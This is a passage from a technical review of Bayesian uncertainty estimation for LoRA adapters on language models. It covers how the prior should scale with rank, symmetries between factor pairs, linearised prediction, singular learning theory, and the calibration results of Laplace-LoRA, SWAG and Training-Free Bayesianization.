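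Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the rule on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with 1,024 examples of news topics or customer reviews and ranks from 4 to 64. They trained each adapter without a prior, fitted a Laplace approximation around it, and chose the $\lambda$ with the best validation NLL from 41 values. The best $\lambda$ fell as $r^{-0.99}$, almost exactly $1/r$. On the news task, it fell from 2,512 at rank 4 to 158 at rank 64, a factor of 16, whereas the rule predicts a factor of 4. With their rule-based $\lambda$, the test NLL rose from 0.37 at rank 4 to 0.49 at rank 64, while the best $\lambda$ gave about 0.30 at every rank.

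They trace the discrepancy to how the predictions were computed. After training, the posterior is centred on fitted factors $\hat B$ and $\hat A$ instead of on zero:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\big(\hat B \hat A + \delta B\, \hat A + \hat B\, \delta A + \delta B\, \delta A\big).$$

Under the prior the centre is zero, so only the last term remains, with the variance $\alpha^2/(r\lambda^2)$ derived above. The test used the linearised predictive, which replaces the network by its first-order approximation in the adapter's parameters. This drops the last term and keeps the two before it. If the entries of $\delta B$ and $\delta A$ have variance $1/\lambda$, those two terms together have variance

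$$\frac{\alpha^2}{r^2 \lambda}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{r} \hat A_{kj}^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{r} \hat B_{ik}^2\Big).$$

Each sum has $r$ terms. If the trained entries don't change size with the rank, the variance is proportional to $1/(r\lambda)$, so holding it constant requires $\lambda \propto 1/r$. The measurements support this, since the logit variance multiplied by $r\lambda$ showed no trend with rank.

The rule is therefore correct for the prior but wrong for this way of predicting. Sampling factors from the posterior and running the real network with them would keep all the terms, and the best $\lambda$ should then fall at a rate between $r^{-1/2}$ and $1/r$. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues did not test that case.

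### Setting the prior before training

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ after training. They either search for the value with the best validation NLL or maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues instead estimate $\theta$ from the pretrained model's errors on the fine-tuning data, before training starts.

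The method assumes that one unknown update lies behind all the labels. On a yes-or-no task, let $e_n$ be the label of example $n$ (0 or 1) minus the pretrained model's probability of "yes". The random noise in two labels is independent, but both errors reflect the same missing update. Using the covariance formula above,

$$\mathbb{E}[e_n e_m] \approx \theta\, \langle g_n, g_m \rangle \quad \text{for } n \neq m.$$

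If the update is large, two reviews with similar gradients should have errors in the same direction. If it is close to zero, their errors should be unrelated. Write $k_{nm}$ for the inner product of the two gradients. Least squares, counting each pair once, then gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{n<m} k_{nm}\, e_n e_m}{\sum_{n<m} k_{nm}^2}.$$

For a single pair with errors of 0.3 each and a gradient inner product of 2, the estimate is $0.09/2 = 0.045$. The method needs pairs because a binary label equals its own square, so one label gives no information about variance beyond what its mean gives.

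The computation took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. In simulations with a known prior, the estimates of $\sigma$ were within 6% of the truth on average. Estimates for individual tasks varied by 11% to 17%, because each task provides only one update to learn from.

On RoBERTa-large, the tests covered four classification tasks, one on news topics and three on the sentiment of reviews. The table shows averages over the four tasks with 1,024 examples, a fifth of which served as validation data:

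| Method | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.65 | 0.071 |
| Laplace, $\lambda$ from marginal likelihood | 0.61 | 0.333 |
| Laplace, matched prior | 0.29 | 0.036 |
| Laplace, $\lambda$ from validation search | 0.23 | 0.027 |
| Laplace, matched prior and temperature | 0.23 | 0.028 |
| Point estimate and temperature | 0.24 | 0.019 |

Among methods that use no validation data, the matched prior had the lowest average NLL at every training-set size from 64 to 4,096 examples. But marginal likelihood overtook it on both movie-review tasks at the largest size, with an NLL of 0.160 against 0.203 on one and 0.284 against 0.296 on the other.

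Temperature scaling the point estimate, shown in the last row of the table, gave nearly the same NLL as the best Bayesian variants and a lower ECE, which weakens the case for the posterior. The matched prior has a clearer advantage when labels are very scarce. With 64 examples, only 13 were available for validation, and the matched prior had an average NLL of 0.40, compared with 0.63 for a point estimate with a fitted temperature. Adding a temperature to the matched prior raised its NLL to 0.52.

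Selecting $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood gave values orders of magnitude smaller than the matched ones, which made the predictions far too uncertain. The formula assumes that the fitted adapter is the peak of the posterior under the given prior, but these adapters were trained without one. When Kuśmierczyk and colleagues retrained them with the matched prior as a penalty, marginal likelihood gave a $\lambda$ close to the matched one and performed equally well. The point estimate also became well calibrated, so the choice of $\lambda$ after training mattered much less. Some of the benefit of a good prior therefore comes from better-regularised training, which doesn't require a posterior. However, the penalty reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets.

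### Equivalent factors with different uncertainties

For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$BA = (BG)(G^{-1}A).$$

The two pairs of factors give the same update and hence the same output for every input, so no amount of data can tell them apart. At rank 1, with a single input and output, the factors are just numbers. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both have the product 6. Now add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each factor. The variance of the product is

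$$\text{Var}[ba] = 0.1^2\,(b^2 + a^2) + 0.1^4,$$

which is about 0.13 for (2, 3) and 0.37 for (1, 6). Two identical models get variances that differ almost threefold, depending only on where the optimiser happened to stop. The exact posterior avoids this, because it covers all equivalent pairs and weights them by the prior. A Gaussian centred on one pair doesn't.

Training with a Gaussian prior removes some of the arbitrariness. Among positive pairs with the product 6, the penalty $b^2 + a^2$ is smallest when both factors are $\sqrt{6}$, so a MAP fit is always balanced. At higher ranks, rotating the factors by an orthogonal $G$ still changes neither the update nor the penalty.

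Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) analysed a further problem with using independent Gaussians for variational inference in neural networks, in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*. The training objective rewards fit to the data and subtracts a penalty for distance from the prior. Under certain conditions, a distribution concentrated on one of many equivalent parameter settings predicts exactly as well as one spread over all of them, but incurs a larger penalty because it is further from the prior. This extra penalty vanishes if the approximation equals the prior, so the objective favours moving the approximation towards the prior and ignoring the data.

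In a linear model where only the average of $K$ weights matters, Kurle and colleagues found that the best independent-Gaussian approximation reverts to the prior as $K$ grows. The conditions for their result hold for shifts and reorderings of weights. Reordering the components of a LoRA adapter is one such case, since it leaves the adapter's weight update unchanged, and a rank-8 adapter has $8! = 40{,}320$ orderings.

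Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, try to use the mismatch between a simple approximation and a symmetric model. They consider Gaussians in which column $i$ of $B$ and row $i$ of $A$ share one variance $d_i$. They prove that any $G$ that turns one distribution of this form into another of the same form must be orthogonal and can mix only components with equal variances. If all the variances differ, $G$ can only reorder components and change their signs.

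In the scalar example, going from (2, 3) to (1, 6) halves the first factor and doubles the second, so their standard deviations change from 0.1 each to 0.05 and 0.2. The product's variance is still 0.13, but the two factors no longer share a variance, so the transformed distribution is outside the family.

This result applies to the approximating family, while the likelihood keeps its full symmetry. It provides a preferred set of components, which makes it meaningful to call a component noisy and remove it. On two language tasks, Doyle and colleagues ranked the components by their learned noise and added them back in that order. This recovered the update much faster than random orderings did and came close to the best possible order. The test supports using the noise to choose a rank, but it doesn't show that the variances are correct.

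The method trained in practice makes the noise in each weight proportional to the weight's size, which restores the symmetry under rescaling. With 10% noise on each factor, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give a product with a variance of 0.72.

### Why linearising the network helps

The pairs with product 6 lie on a curve, while a Gaussian spreads along straight lines. The line that touches the curve at (2, 3) consists of the points $(2 + 2t,\ 3 - 3t)$, and the product along it is

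$$(2 + 2t)(3 - 3t) = 6\,(1 - t^2).$$

Near $t = 0$ the product hardly changes, so the loss has no curvature in this direction and the Laplace approximation keeps the full prior variance, which is 10 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Even with plenty of data, the product of the sampled factors averages about 1.4 instead of 6. In the linearised model the product is 6 along the entire line, so with the same samples it still averages 6.

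Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) give the general version of this argument in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They split each sample from the Laplace posterior into a part that changes the predictions on the training data to first order and a part that doesn't. When a network has many more weights than training examples, most directions fall into the second part, and all the variance in those directions comes from the prior. The second part doesn't affect the linearised network's training predictions, but it does change the real network's, and the samples stop fitting the data.

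On handwritten digits, a network of 44,000 weights was right only 15% of the time when sampled weights were run through the real network, compared with 93% when its predictions were linearised. Another sampler takes several small steps, each only along directions that change the training predictions, and recomputes those directions at every step. It reached 99% without linearising, which supports the explanation. These results are from small image classifiers in 2024, but the problem grows with the number of surplus parameters. Laplace-LoRA, the version of the method for adapters, also uses linearised predictions.

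Linearising doesn't remove the dependence on the chosen factors altogether. Suppose the data determine the product with precision $\kappa$. The linearised Laplace variance of the product is then

$$\frac{b^2 + a^2}{\kappa\,(b^2 + a^2) + \lambda}.$$

With $\kappa = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance is 0.01 for both (2, 3) and (1, 6). With $\kappa = 0$, it is 130 for (2, 3) and 370 for (1, 6). The two factorizations give nearly the same variance except where the data are uninformative, which is where epistemic uncertainty matters most. Roy and colleagues add that the commonly used diagonal and block-diagonal covariances also break the invariance, and Laplace approximations for large adapters need such simplifications.

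### When the loss is not quadratic

The pairs of numbers with product 6 form a smooth curve, but those with product 0 form two straight lines that cross at the origin, where the quadratic approximation behind the Laplace method fails. Such crossings occur in LoRA whenever its rank is higher than the task requires, because every unneeded component must contribute zero.

Suppose there are 100 observations of $ba$ with a noise variance of 1, their average is exactly zero, and $\lambda = 1$. The most probable factors are (0, 0). The training loss is proportional to $(ba)^2$, whose second derivatives are all zero at the origin, so the Laplace approximation is identical to the prior. The variance of the product depends on how one computes it:

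| Calculation | Variance of $ba$ |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.007 |
| Laplace, multiplying sampled factors | 1 |
| Laplace, linearised | 0 |

Multiplying samples makes no use of the 100 observations, while linearising gives zero uncertainty. The approximation works again away from the crossing. At (0, 2), where the product is also 0, the linearised variance is 0.01. LoRA training starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so without a prior an unneeded component may well stay near such a point. A prior during training balances the factors of the needed components, but it also pushes unneeded components towards the crossing.

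A model is singular if different parameters give the same predictions in such a way that no quadratic approximation describes the loss properly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the curvature with a measure of volume. Let $K$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution, which is zero when they match. With $n$ examples, the posterior concentrates on parameters for which $K$ is below roughly $1/n$. The volume of that region shrinks as $n^{-k/2}$ in a regular model with $k$ parameters and, apart from logarithmic factors, as $n^{-\ell}$ in a singular model, where $\ell$ is the learning coefficient, which mathematicians call the real log canonical threshold.

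In the unit square, the region where $b^2 + a^2 < 0.0001$ covers 0.008% of the area, while the region where $(ba)^2 < 0.0001$ covers 5.6%. The learning coefficient $\ell$ is 1 in the first case, which is half the number of parameters, and 1/2 in the second. It also determines how fast a Bayesian model learns, since the expected divergence between the truth and the posterior predictive is about $\ell/n$ for large $n$.

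Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, work out the coefficient for LoRA. When the data can distinguish all the relevant updates, they get a formula already known from regression with low-rank matrices. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix at rank 8, half the parameter count is 32,768. If the true update has rank 8, the formula gives 32,736, because the 64 directions of the symmetry $G$ no longer add one half each. If the pretrained weights are already right and the true update is zero, it gives only 16,376. A component that the task needs adds about 4,096 to the coefficient, while an unneeded one adds about 2,048 because only one of its two factors has to be zero.

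### Which updates the data can reveal

An adapter sits inside a network, and some changes to its weights may have no effect on the outputs for the available data. Let $h(x)$ be the activations entering the adapted layer and $u(x)$ the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. To first order, an update changes the network's output by $\langle \Phi(x), \Delta W \rangle$, where $\Phi(x) = u(x)h(x)^\top$ is the gradient $g(x)$ from above arranged as a matrix. With unit Gaussian noise, the divergence between a true update $B_0A_0$ and a candidate $BA$ is

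$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \Phi(x),\, BA - B_0A_0 \rangle^2\big].$$

Ferry and colleagues average every product of two entries of $\Phi(x)$ and collect the averages in a matrix they call the forward-backward covariance. Its null space contains the changes that cannot be detected from any input in the training distribution. In the two-weight example, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ could not be detected because every training input was (1, 1).

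A large null space need not affect LoRA. If the true update has rank $\rho$, the difference $BA - B_0A_0$ has rank at most $r + \rho$, so the known formula still holds if the null space contains no nonzero matrix of rank $r + \rho$ or less. If it does, different updates may fit the data equally well, and the coefficient can fall. In a 2-by-2 example at rank 1, the true update has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient is 3/2 when the data determine all four entries, and 1 when they determine all but the top-right one.

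The posterior may not give more weight to the true update than to others that the data can't distinguish from it. Ferry and colleagues construct a 3-by-3 case in which the true update has rank 1, but the posterior increasingly concentrates around a rank-2 update as the data grow. The two updates make the same predictions on the training distribution but could differ on other inputs. A Gaussian fitted around either one would miss that difference.

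These results rest on the strong assumptions that the network has one output and one adapted layer, its linear approximation is exact, the noise is Gaussian, and some adapter of the chosen rank generates the data. They also apply in the limit of many examples.

The experiments compare sampling-based estimates of $\ell$ with the value that the Laplace approximation implies. The first experiment used synthetic data and features from a small random network. When the adapter's rank equalled the true rank of 2, the two agreed in every layer. When a rank-8 adapter had to learn a rank-1 update, the estimates were far above the Laplace value, because the approximation treats the extra components as if the data didn't constrain them. Both sets of estimates were below the formula for fully informative data.

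The second experiment used 500 images to adapt two networks trained on upright digits to digits rotated by 25 degrees. Most estimates matched the Laplace value, but those for the first layer of one network and the first block of the other didn't. The linear approximation's error was small early in fine-tuning but eventually grew as large as the change in the output. Ferry and colleagues therefore regard the theory as describing the region around the pretrained model, not the whole course of fine-tuning.

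The third experiment used a linearised RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of RoBERTa-large, to rate the similarity of 512 sentence pairs, with one attention matrix adapted at a time at rank 8. The formula for fully informative data gives a coefficient of 6,112. All the estimates were below 256, since 512 examples can constrain at most 512 directions and each counts for one half. The estimates also varied strongly between layers, so adapters with the same rank and parameter count can differ greatly in how much the data constrain them. None of the three experiments measured calibration, and whether a posterior that accounts for this geometry would give better probabilities remains untested.

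## How is a posterior fitted around an adapter that is already trained?

The simplest way to get an adapter posterior is to train the adapter as usual and then fit a Gaussian around the trained weights. Those weights are the mean, or close to it, so only the covariance has to be found. It can come from the curvature of the loss (the Laplace approximation), from the movement of the weights late in training (SWAG), or from a search for how much noise the adapter tolerates (Training-Free Bayesianization).

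### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B in the standard way, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer and on the output layer. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, keeps the trained values $\hat\theta$ and expands the log posterior around them to second order. The result is a Gaussian:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

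Here $F$ is the curvature of the training loss. The exact second derivatives can be negative in some directions, which could give negative variances, so Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information instead. For each training example, they take the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, multiply it by its transpose, and average over answers drawn from the model's predictions.

When a model predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $q$, that example adds $q(1-q)$ to the curvature of the loss in the logit. This is 0.09 at $q = 0.9$ but only about 0.001 at $q = 0.999$. Lower curvature means a wider posterior, so the posterior is wider for an adapter whose predictions on its training data are close to certain. The extra width counteracts some of the adapter's overconfidence.

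Because $F$ is too big to store in full, Yang and colleagues keep one block for each factor matrix, treating $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers, and compress each block with Kronecker factors. If a linear layer receives the input $a$ and the loss has gradient $g$ with respect to its output, the gradient with respect to its weights is $g a^\top$. The block is then approximately

$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx N\; \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[g g^\top],$$

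where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation averages the inputs and the gradients separately, as if they were unrelated.

For the matrix $A$ of a rank-8 adapter on a 4096-by-4096 layer, $g$ has 8 entries and $a$ has 4096, so one factor is 8 by 8 and the other is 4096 by 4096, the same size as the frozen weight matrix. For $B$, $g$ has 4096 entries and $a$ has 8, so storing the large factors for both matrices would take twice the memory of the original weight matrix and cancel the memory saving from LoRA.

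Laplace-LoRA therefore uses a low-rank approximation of the large factor, without ever building the factor itself. It keeps a 4096-by-10 matrix, appends each new input or gradient vector as an extra column, computes a singular value decomposition, and discards all but the ten largest components. The matrix has 40,960 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the full factor.

With ten components, the data can reduce the variance in at most $8 \times 10 = 80$ of the 32,768 directions in $A$. The other 32,688 keep the full prior variance $1/\lambda$, so the posterior depends heavily on $\lambda$.

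### Choosing λ and making a prediction

One way to choose $\lambda$ uses only the training set. It maximises the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, which for $k$ adapter parameters is

$$\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 - \frac12 \log\det(F + \lambda I).$$

A large $\lambda$ makes the fitted weights improbable under the prior, while a small one spreads the prior over many settings that the data rule out. Setting the derivative to zero gives

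$$\lambda \lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f_i}{f_i + \lambda},$$

where the $f_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. The right-hand side counts the directions that the data determine. After compression it can't exceed 80 for each such factor matrix of 32,768 weights, so at the optimum the prior's standard deviation is at least 20 times the typical size of a fitted weight. This favours a wide prior. Yang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, and hence without a prior, which Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found can push $\lambda$ far too low.

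The alternative is to hold out a fifth of the training data and choose the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest NLL there.

Laplace-LoRA makes its predictions with the linearised network, in which the logits for an input $x$ are Gaussian:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\; J \Sigma J^\top\big),$$

where $J$ holds the gradients of the logits with respect to the adapter parameters. One draws samples of the logits, converts each to probabilities, and averages. The network doesn't have to run again for each sample, but it does need a gradient for every possible answer.

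The samples must account for the covariance between logits. Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" differ by 3 on average, each has variance 10, and their covariance is 9.9. Their difference then has a variance of $10 + 10 - 2 \times 9.9 = 0.2$, and the predicted probability is about 95%. Ignoring the covariance would give a variance of 20 and a probability of about 73%. In tests on LLaMA2-7B, joint sampling, which includes the covariance, consistently had the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL. Shortcuts that left out the covariance sometimes did considerably worse.

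Both $B$ and $A$ are random in this method. To first order, the covariance of a weight update, with its columns stacked into one vector, is

$$(\hat A^\top \otimes I)\,\Sigma_B\,(\hat A \otimes I) + (I \otimes \hat B)\,\Sigma_A\,(I \otimes \hat B^\top).$$

Its rank is at most 65,472 for a 4096-by-4096 matrix, which is the number of directions given in the previous section. $B$ and $A$ have separate blocks in each layer, so there is no covariance between them or between layers.

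Dropping those covariances can inflate the uncertainty. Take the scalar factors (2, 3) from the previous section, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and data that determine their product to a precision of 100. The full linearised calculation gives the product a variance of 0.01. Using separate blocks gives 0.02, because this method computes each factor's variance as if the other were known and then adds the two contributions. With $K$ blocks, the predictive variance can be up to $K$ times too large.

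### What Laplace-LoRA achieved and where it failed

These are the original 2023 results for LLaMA2-7B, with $\lambda$ chosen by marginal likelihood. ECE is in percentage points:

| Dataset | Training examples | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 31.2 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 31.0 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.49 |
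| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 23.0 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

ARC and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice science tests, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy changed by at most about one point. The method helped most where the point estimate was badly overconfident, and on BoolQ there was little overconfidence to correct.

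Temperature scaling reduced NLL nearly as much as Laplace-LoRA when Yang and colleagues gave both methods the same validation set. The average over the six datasets fell from 1.42 to 0.60 with temperature scaling and to 0.57 with Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA also had the lower ECE on five of the six.

On Mistral-7B, Laplace-LoRA overcorrected for overconfidence. It improved the NLL on ARC-Easy from 0.75 to 0.48, but the ECE rose from 8.5 to 21.6. Accuracy was 89.4%, so overconfidence could account for at most 10.6 points of the ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

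Keeping only the diagonal of the curvature gave worse results. For RoBERTa-large on a paraphrase-detection task, it raised ECE from 9.3 to 28.3, whereas the Kronecker version lowered it to 6.2. On LLaMA2-7B, the diagonal version did much better when $\lambda$ was chosen on validation data, which suggests that much of the problem came from the overall scale of the covariance.

Computing the curvature added 1–5% to the memory used in fine-tuning and about 10% to the time. Most of the extra time went on repeating the calculation at ten checkpoints. Prediction is more demanding. In 2026, Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA used far more memory at prediction time than other methods on Qwen3 models, especially large ones, and that its results were inconsistent across datasets.

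### SWAG: using the path of training

SWAG estimates the covariance from weights visited during training. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied it to rank-8 adapters on LLaMA2-7B. They trained at a constant learning rate, half the maximum used in ordinary fine-tuning, so that the weights kept moving around a good solution. They generally recorded the weights once per pass through the data.

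The method stores a running mean of each adapter weight, a running mean of its square, and the last $K$ deviations from the running mean. If four recordings of one weight are 1, 3, 2 and 2, the mean is 2 and the mean square is 4.5, so the variance is $4.5 - 2^2 = 0.5$. The deviations, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, record which weights moved together. The approximate posterior is

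$$\mathcal{N}\Big(\bar\theta,\; \tfrac12\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \tfrac{1}{K-1} D D^\top\big)\Big).$$

SWAG stores $K + 2$ copies of the adapter. It treats all entries of $B$ and $A$ as random, and unlike Laplace-LoRA's blocks, the matrix $DD^\top$ can capture correlations between $B$ and $A$ and between layers. To first order, the weight update varies in the same 65,472 directions. SWAG runs each sample through the real network instead of linearising it, so the 15 samples that Onal and colleagues drew require 15 runs of the network for every prediction.

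They also tested MultiSWAG, which combines the posteriors from five separate training runs. The table compares these methods on two datasets:

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA NLL | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 77.9% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 1.14 |
| Five ordinary adapters | 78.0% | 0.68 | 57.6% | 1.08 |
| Mean weights only | 81.2% | 1.00 | 63.5% | 1.87 |
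| SWAG | 81.9% | 0.60 | 62.3% | 1.12 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.8% | 0.49 | 66.5% | 0.91 |

Averaging the weights raised accuracy but made the model more overconfident. Sampling around the average, as SWAG does, lowered the NLL but did not consistently improve accuracy. SWAG was not compared with temperature scaling, which may achieve some of the same improvement with less computation. On a third dataset, CommonsenseQA, SWAG's NLL was 0.79, worse than the point estimate's 0.69.

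Onal and colleagues describe MultiSWAG as on par with Laplace-LoRA, but they copied the Laplace figures from Yang and colleagues, whose point estimates were quite different from their own. On ARC-Challenge, Laplace-LoRA lowered NLL from 3.28 to 0.88, while MultiSWAG lowered it from 1.14 to 0.91. The similar final values don't show that the two methods would do equally well from the same adapter.

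After training on OpenBookQA, single-run SWAG had a worse NLL than the point estimate on all four test sets from other sources. On law questions, for example, its NLL was 1.64, compared with 1.40 for the point estimate.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. For one weight with a quadratic loss of curvature $h$ and gradient noise of variance $s^2$, training with a small learning rate $\eta$ leaves the weight fluctuating with a variance of about $\eta s^2 / (2h)$. Halving the learning rate therefore halves this variance, although the posterior does not depend on the learning rate.

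The error is largest in directions that the training data don't constrain. In the two-weight example, every training input was (1, 1), so the gradient along (1, −1) is always zero and training never moves the weights in that direction. SWAG would therefore give a variance of zero at the input (1, −1), where the full posterior has a variance of 10. The Laplace approximation gives the correct variance here because it keeps the prior variance in directions without curvature.

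### TFB: how much noise can the adapter tolerate?

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and increases the noise until performance starts to drop. The method, TFB, needs neither gradients nor a record of training.

Only the $A$ side is random. TFB first computes the singular value decomposition $B = U \operatorname{diag}(d) V^\top$ and rewrites the adapter as the equivalent pair $B' = U\operatorname{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^\top A$. It then adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma/d_i$ to every entry in row $i$ of $A'$. If $Z$ is an $r \times n_{\text{in}}$ matrix of standard Gaussian noise, the singular values cancel:

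$$\Delta W = B'\big(A' + \operatorname{diag}(\sigma/d)\,Z\big) = BA + \sigma\, U Z.$$

The update is exactly Gaussian, with covariance $\sigma^2 I \otimes UU^\top$. It is "low-rank isotropic" because its variance is $\sigma^2$ in a limited set of directions (32,768 for a 4096-by-4096 matrix at rank 8) and zero in the rest.

With this construction, the noise in $BA$ doesn't depend on which of the equivalent factor pairs is used. Replacing $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ leaves the column space of $B$ unchanged, and $UU^\top$ depends only on that space. In the scalar case, TFB adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma/2$ to $A$ when $B = 2$ and $A = 3$, and $\sigma$ when $B = 1$ and $A = 6$, so the product has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both cases. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $A$ in both cases would give the product a standard deviation of $2\sigma$ for the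 first pair and $\sigma$ for the second.

The cancellation requires every $d_i$ to be positive. It also makes the noise in the weight update as large for a component the adapter barely uses as for an important one.

TFB uses the same $\sigma$ for all layers and chooses the largest value that changes the NLL on an "anchor" dataset by no more than a set tolerance. In the main experiments, the anchor set was 500 training questions labelled with the adapter's own answers, and the tolerance was 0.3% of the original NLL. A five-step binary search covered values of $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.015.

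With Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary adapters, TFB lowered the average NLL over the six datasets in the Laplace-LoRA table from 0.73 to 0.55. ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.4 to 11.6, which is still poor. TFB gave better results with adapters trained by the variational method BLoB. Shi and colleagues discarded BLoB's learned noise and kept only the mean, which had an average NLL of 0.49 and an average ECE of 9.1. TFB reduced these to 0.39 and 4.4. The BLoB mean alone had a better NLL than an ordinary adapter with TFB, so the choice of mean matters at least as much as the noise added afterwards.

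In the same experiments, Laplace-LoRA raised the NLL on ARC-Easy from 0.46 to 1.04. The model was again severely underconfident, since its accuracy was about 91% but an NLL of 1.04 corresponds to a typical probability of only 35% for the correct answer.

The search took about 20 minutes on most datasets at the batch size used for fine-tuning. It took 3.6 times as long as fine-tuning on the 640 Winogrande sentences, but less than a quarter as long as fine-tuning on BoolQ. It needed less memory than fine-tuning because it computes no gradients. Prediction then takes ten runs of the network.

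TFB can't represent uncertainty that differs between directions in its subspace. In the two-weight example, equal noise on both weights gives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same predictive variance, whereas the full posterior gives them variances of 0.53 and 10. The search would also choose the noise level from its effect at (1, 1), the only training input. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that isotropic noise may miss more complex patterns of uncertainty.

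### An inferred posterior or a tuned perturbation?

A tolerance of 0.3% looks like a setting chosen because it works. Shi and colleagues answer this with a theorem that links TFB to generalised variational inference, which minimises

$$\ell(\sigma) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\sigma \,\Vert\, p\big).$$

Here $\ell(\sigma)$ is the average NLL with noise $\sigma$, $q_\sigma$ is the noisy adapter's distribution, $p$ is the prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q_\sigma$ and $p$. With $N$ training examples, setting $\beta = 1/N$ gives ordinary variational inference. By the theorem, for every $\beta > 0$ there is a tolerance at which TFB's search finds the same $\sigma$.

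The proof assumes that $\ell$ is convex in $\sigma$ over the range considered and that the prior is wider than any noise in that range. The divergence then falls as $\sigma$ grows, so minimising it subject to a limit on the NLL means choosing the largest $\sigma$ the limit allows.

Two further assumptions weaken the link to Bayesian inference. First, the prior is centred on the trained weights, although a prior should describe what was plausible before training. Second, the divergence between a low-rank Gaussian and a full-rank prior is infinite, so the proof projects the prior onto the adapter's subspace, which also comes from training. The theorem therefore concerns the width of the distribution and takes its centre and directions as given.

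It also doesn't establish that 0.3% is the right tolerance. Suppose the NLL rises by $\tfrac12 c\sigma^2$ and the prior is very wide. With $k$ random directions, the divergence is $-k\log\sigma$ plus a constant, and the best $\sigma$ satisfies $c\sigma^2 = \beta k$, which raises the NLL by $\beta k/2$. For a single matrix with $k = 32{,}768$ and an anchor NLL of 0.1, a 0.3% rise is 0.0003, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-8}$. With 640 examples, ordinary variational inference uses $\beta = 1/640$, about 85,000 times larger, so in this calculation the tolerance is equivalent to counting every training example about 85,000 times.

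The fitted noise scales are further evidence of this. The medium Winogrande training set is about four times as large as the small one, so the posterior's standard deviation should roughly halve in directions that the data determine. TFB's search gave 0.0045 for the small set and 0.0044 for the medium one, which differ by less than the resolution of the search.

The shape of the noise made little difference to calibration either. With the BLoB means, average NLL was 0.385 for TFB, 0.387 with equal noise on every entry of $A'$, and 0.398 with equal noise on every entry of the full weight update. On a combined dataset, restricting the noise to the last layer gave an ECE of 1.1, about the same as noise in all layers, and cut prediction time from 1,114 to 182 seconds. These results are good in practice, but they suggest that the calibration gains depend mainly on adding a suitable amount of noise,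 and less on its shape or location.

Shi and colleagues also tested TFB on a toy regression problem with 20 points, where the predictions spread out beyond the range of the data. They tried five noise scales and highlighted the one that worked well. The example shows that adding simple noise to trained weights can produce uncertainty that grows with distance from the data, but it doesn't test whether the search finds the right amount of noise.

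On this evidence, TFB as used is a tuned perturbation with a variational interpretation. Other methods can be tuned too. SWAG has a multiplier for its sampling noise, and Laplace-LoRA can choose $\lambda$ on validation data. Yang and colleagues examined the effect of choosing $\lambda$ this way in a version of Laplace-LoRA that makes only the output layer's adapter random. On the small Winogrande set, ECE fell from 22.8 with $\lambda$ chosen by marginal likelihood to 11.6 with a validation set, because the search could widen the last layer's posterior until the logits varied enough. In the full Laplace posterior, however, almost all of the variation in the logits came from earlier layers, so tuning had improved the probabilities by assigning the uncertainty to the wrong weights.

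## How is a posterior learned while the adapter is being trained?

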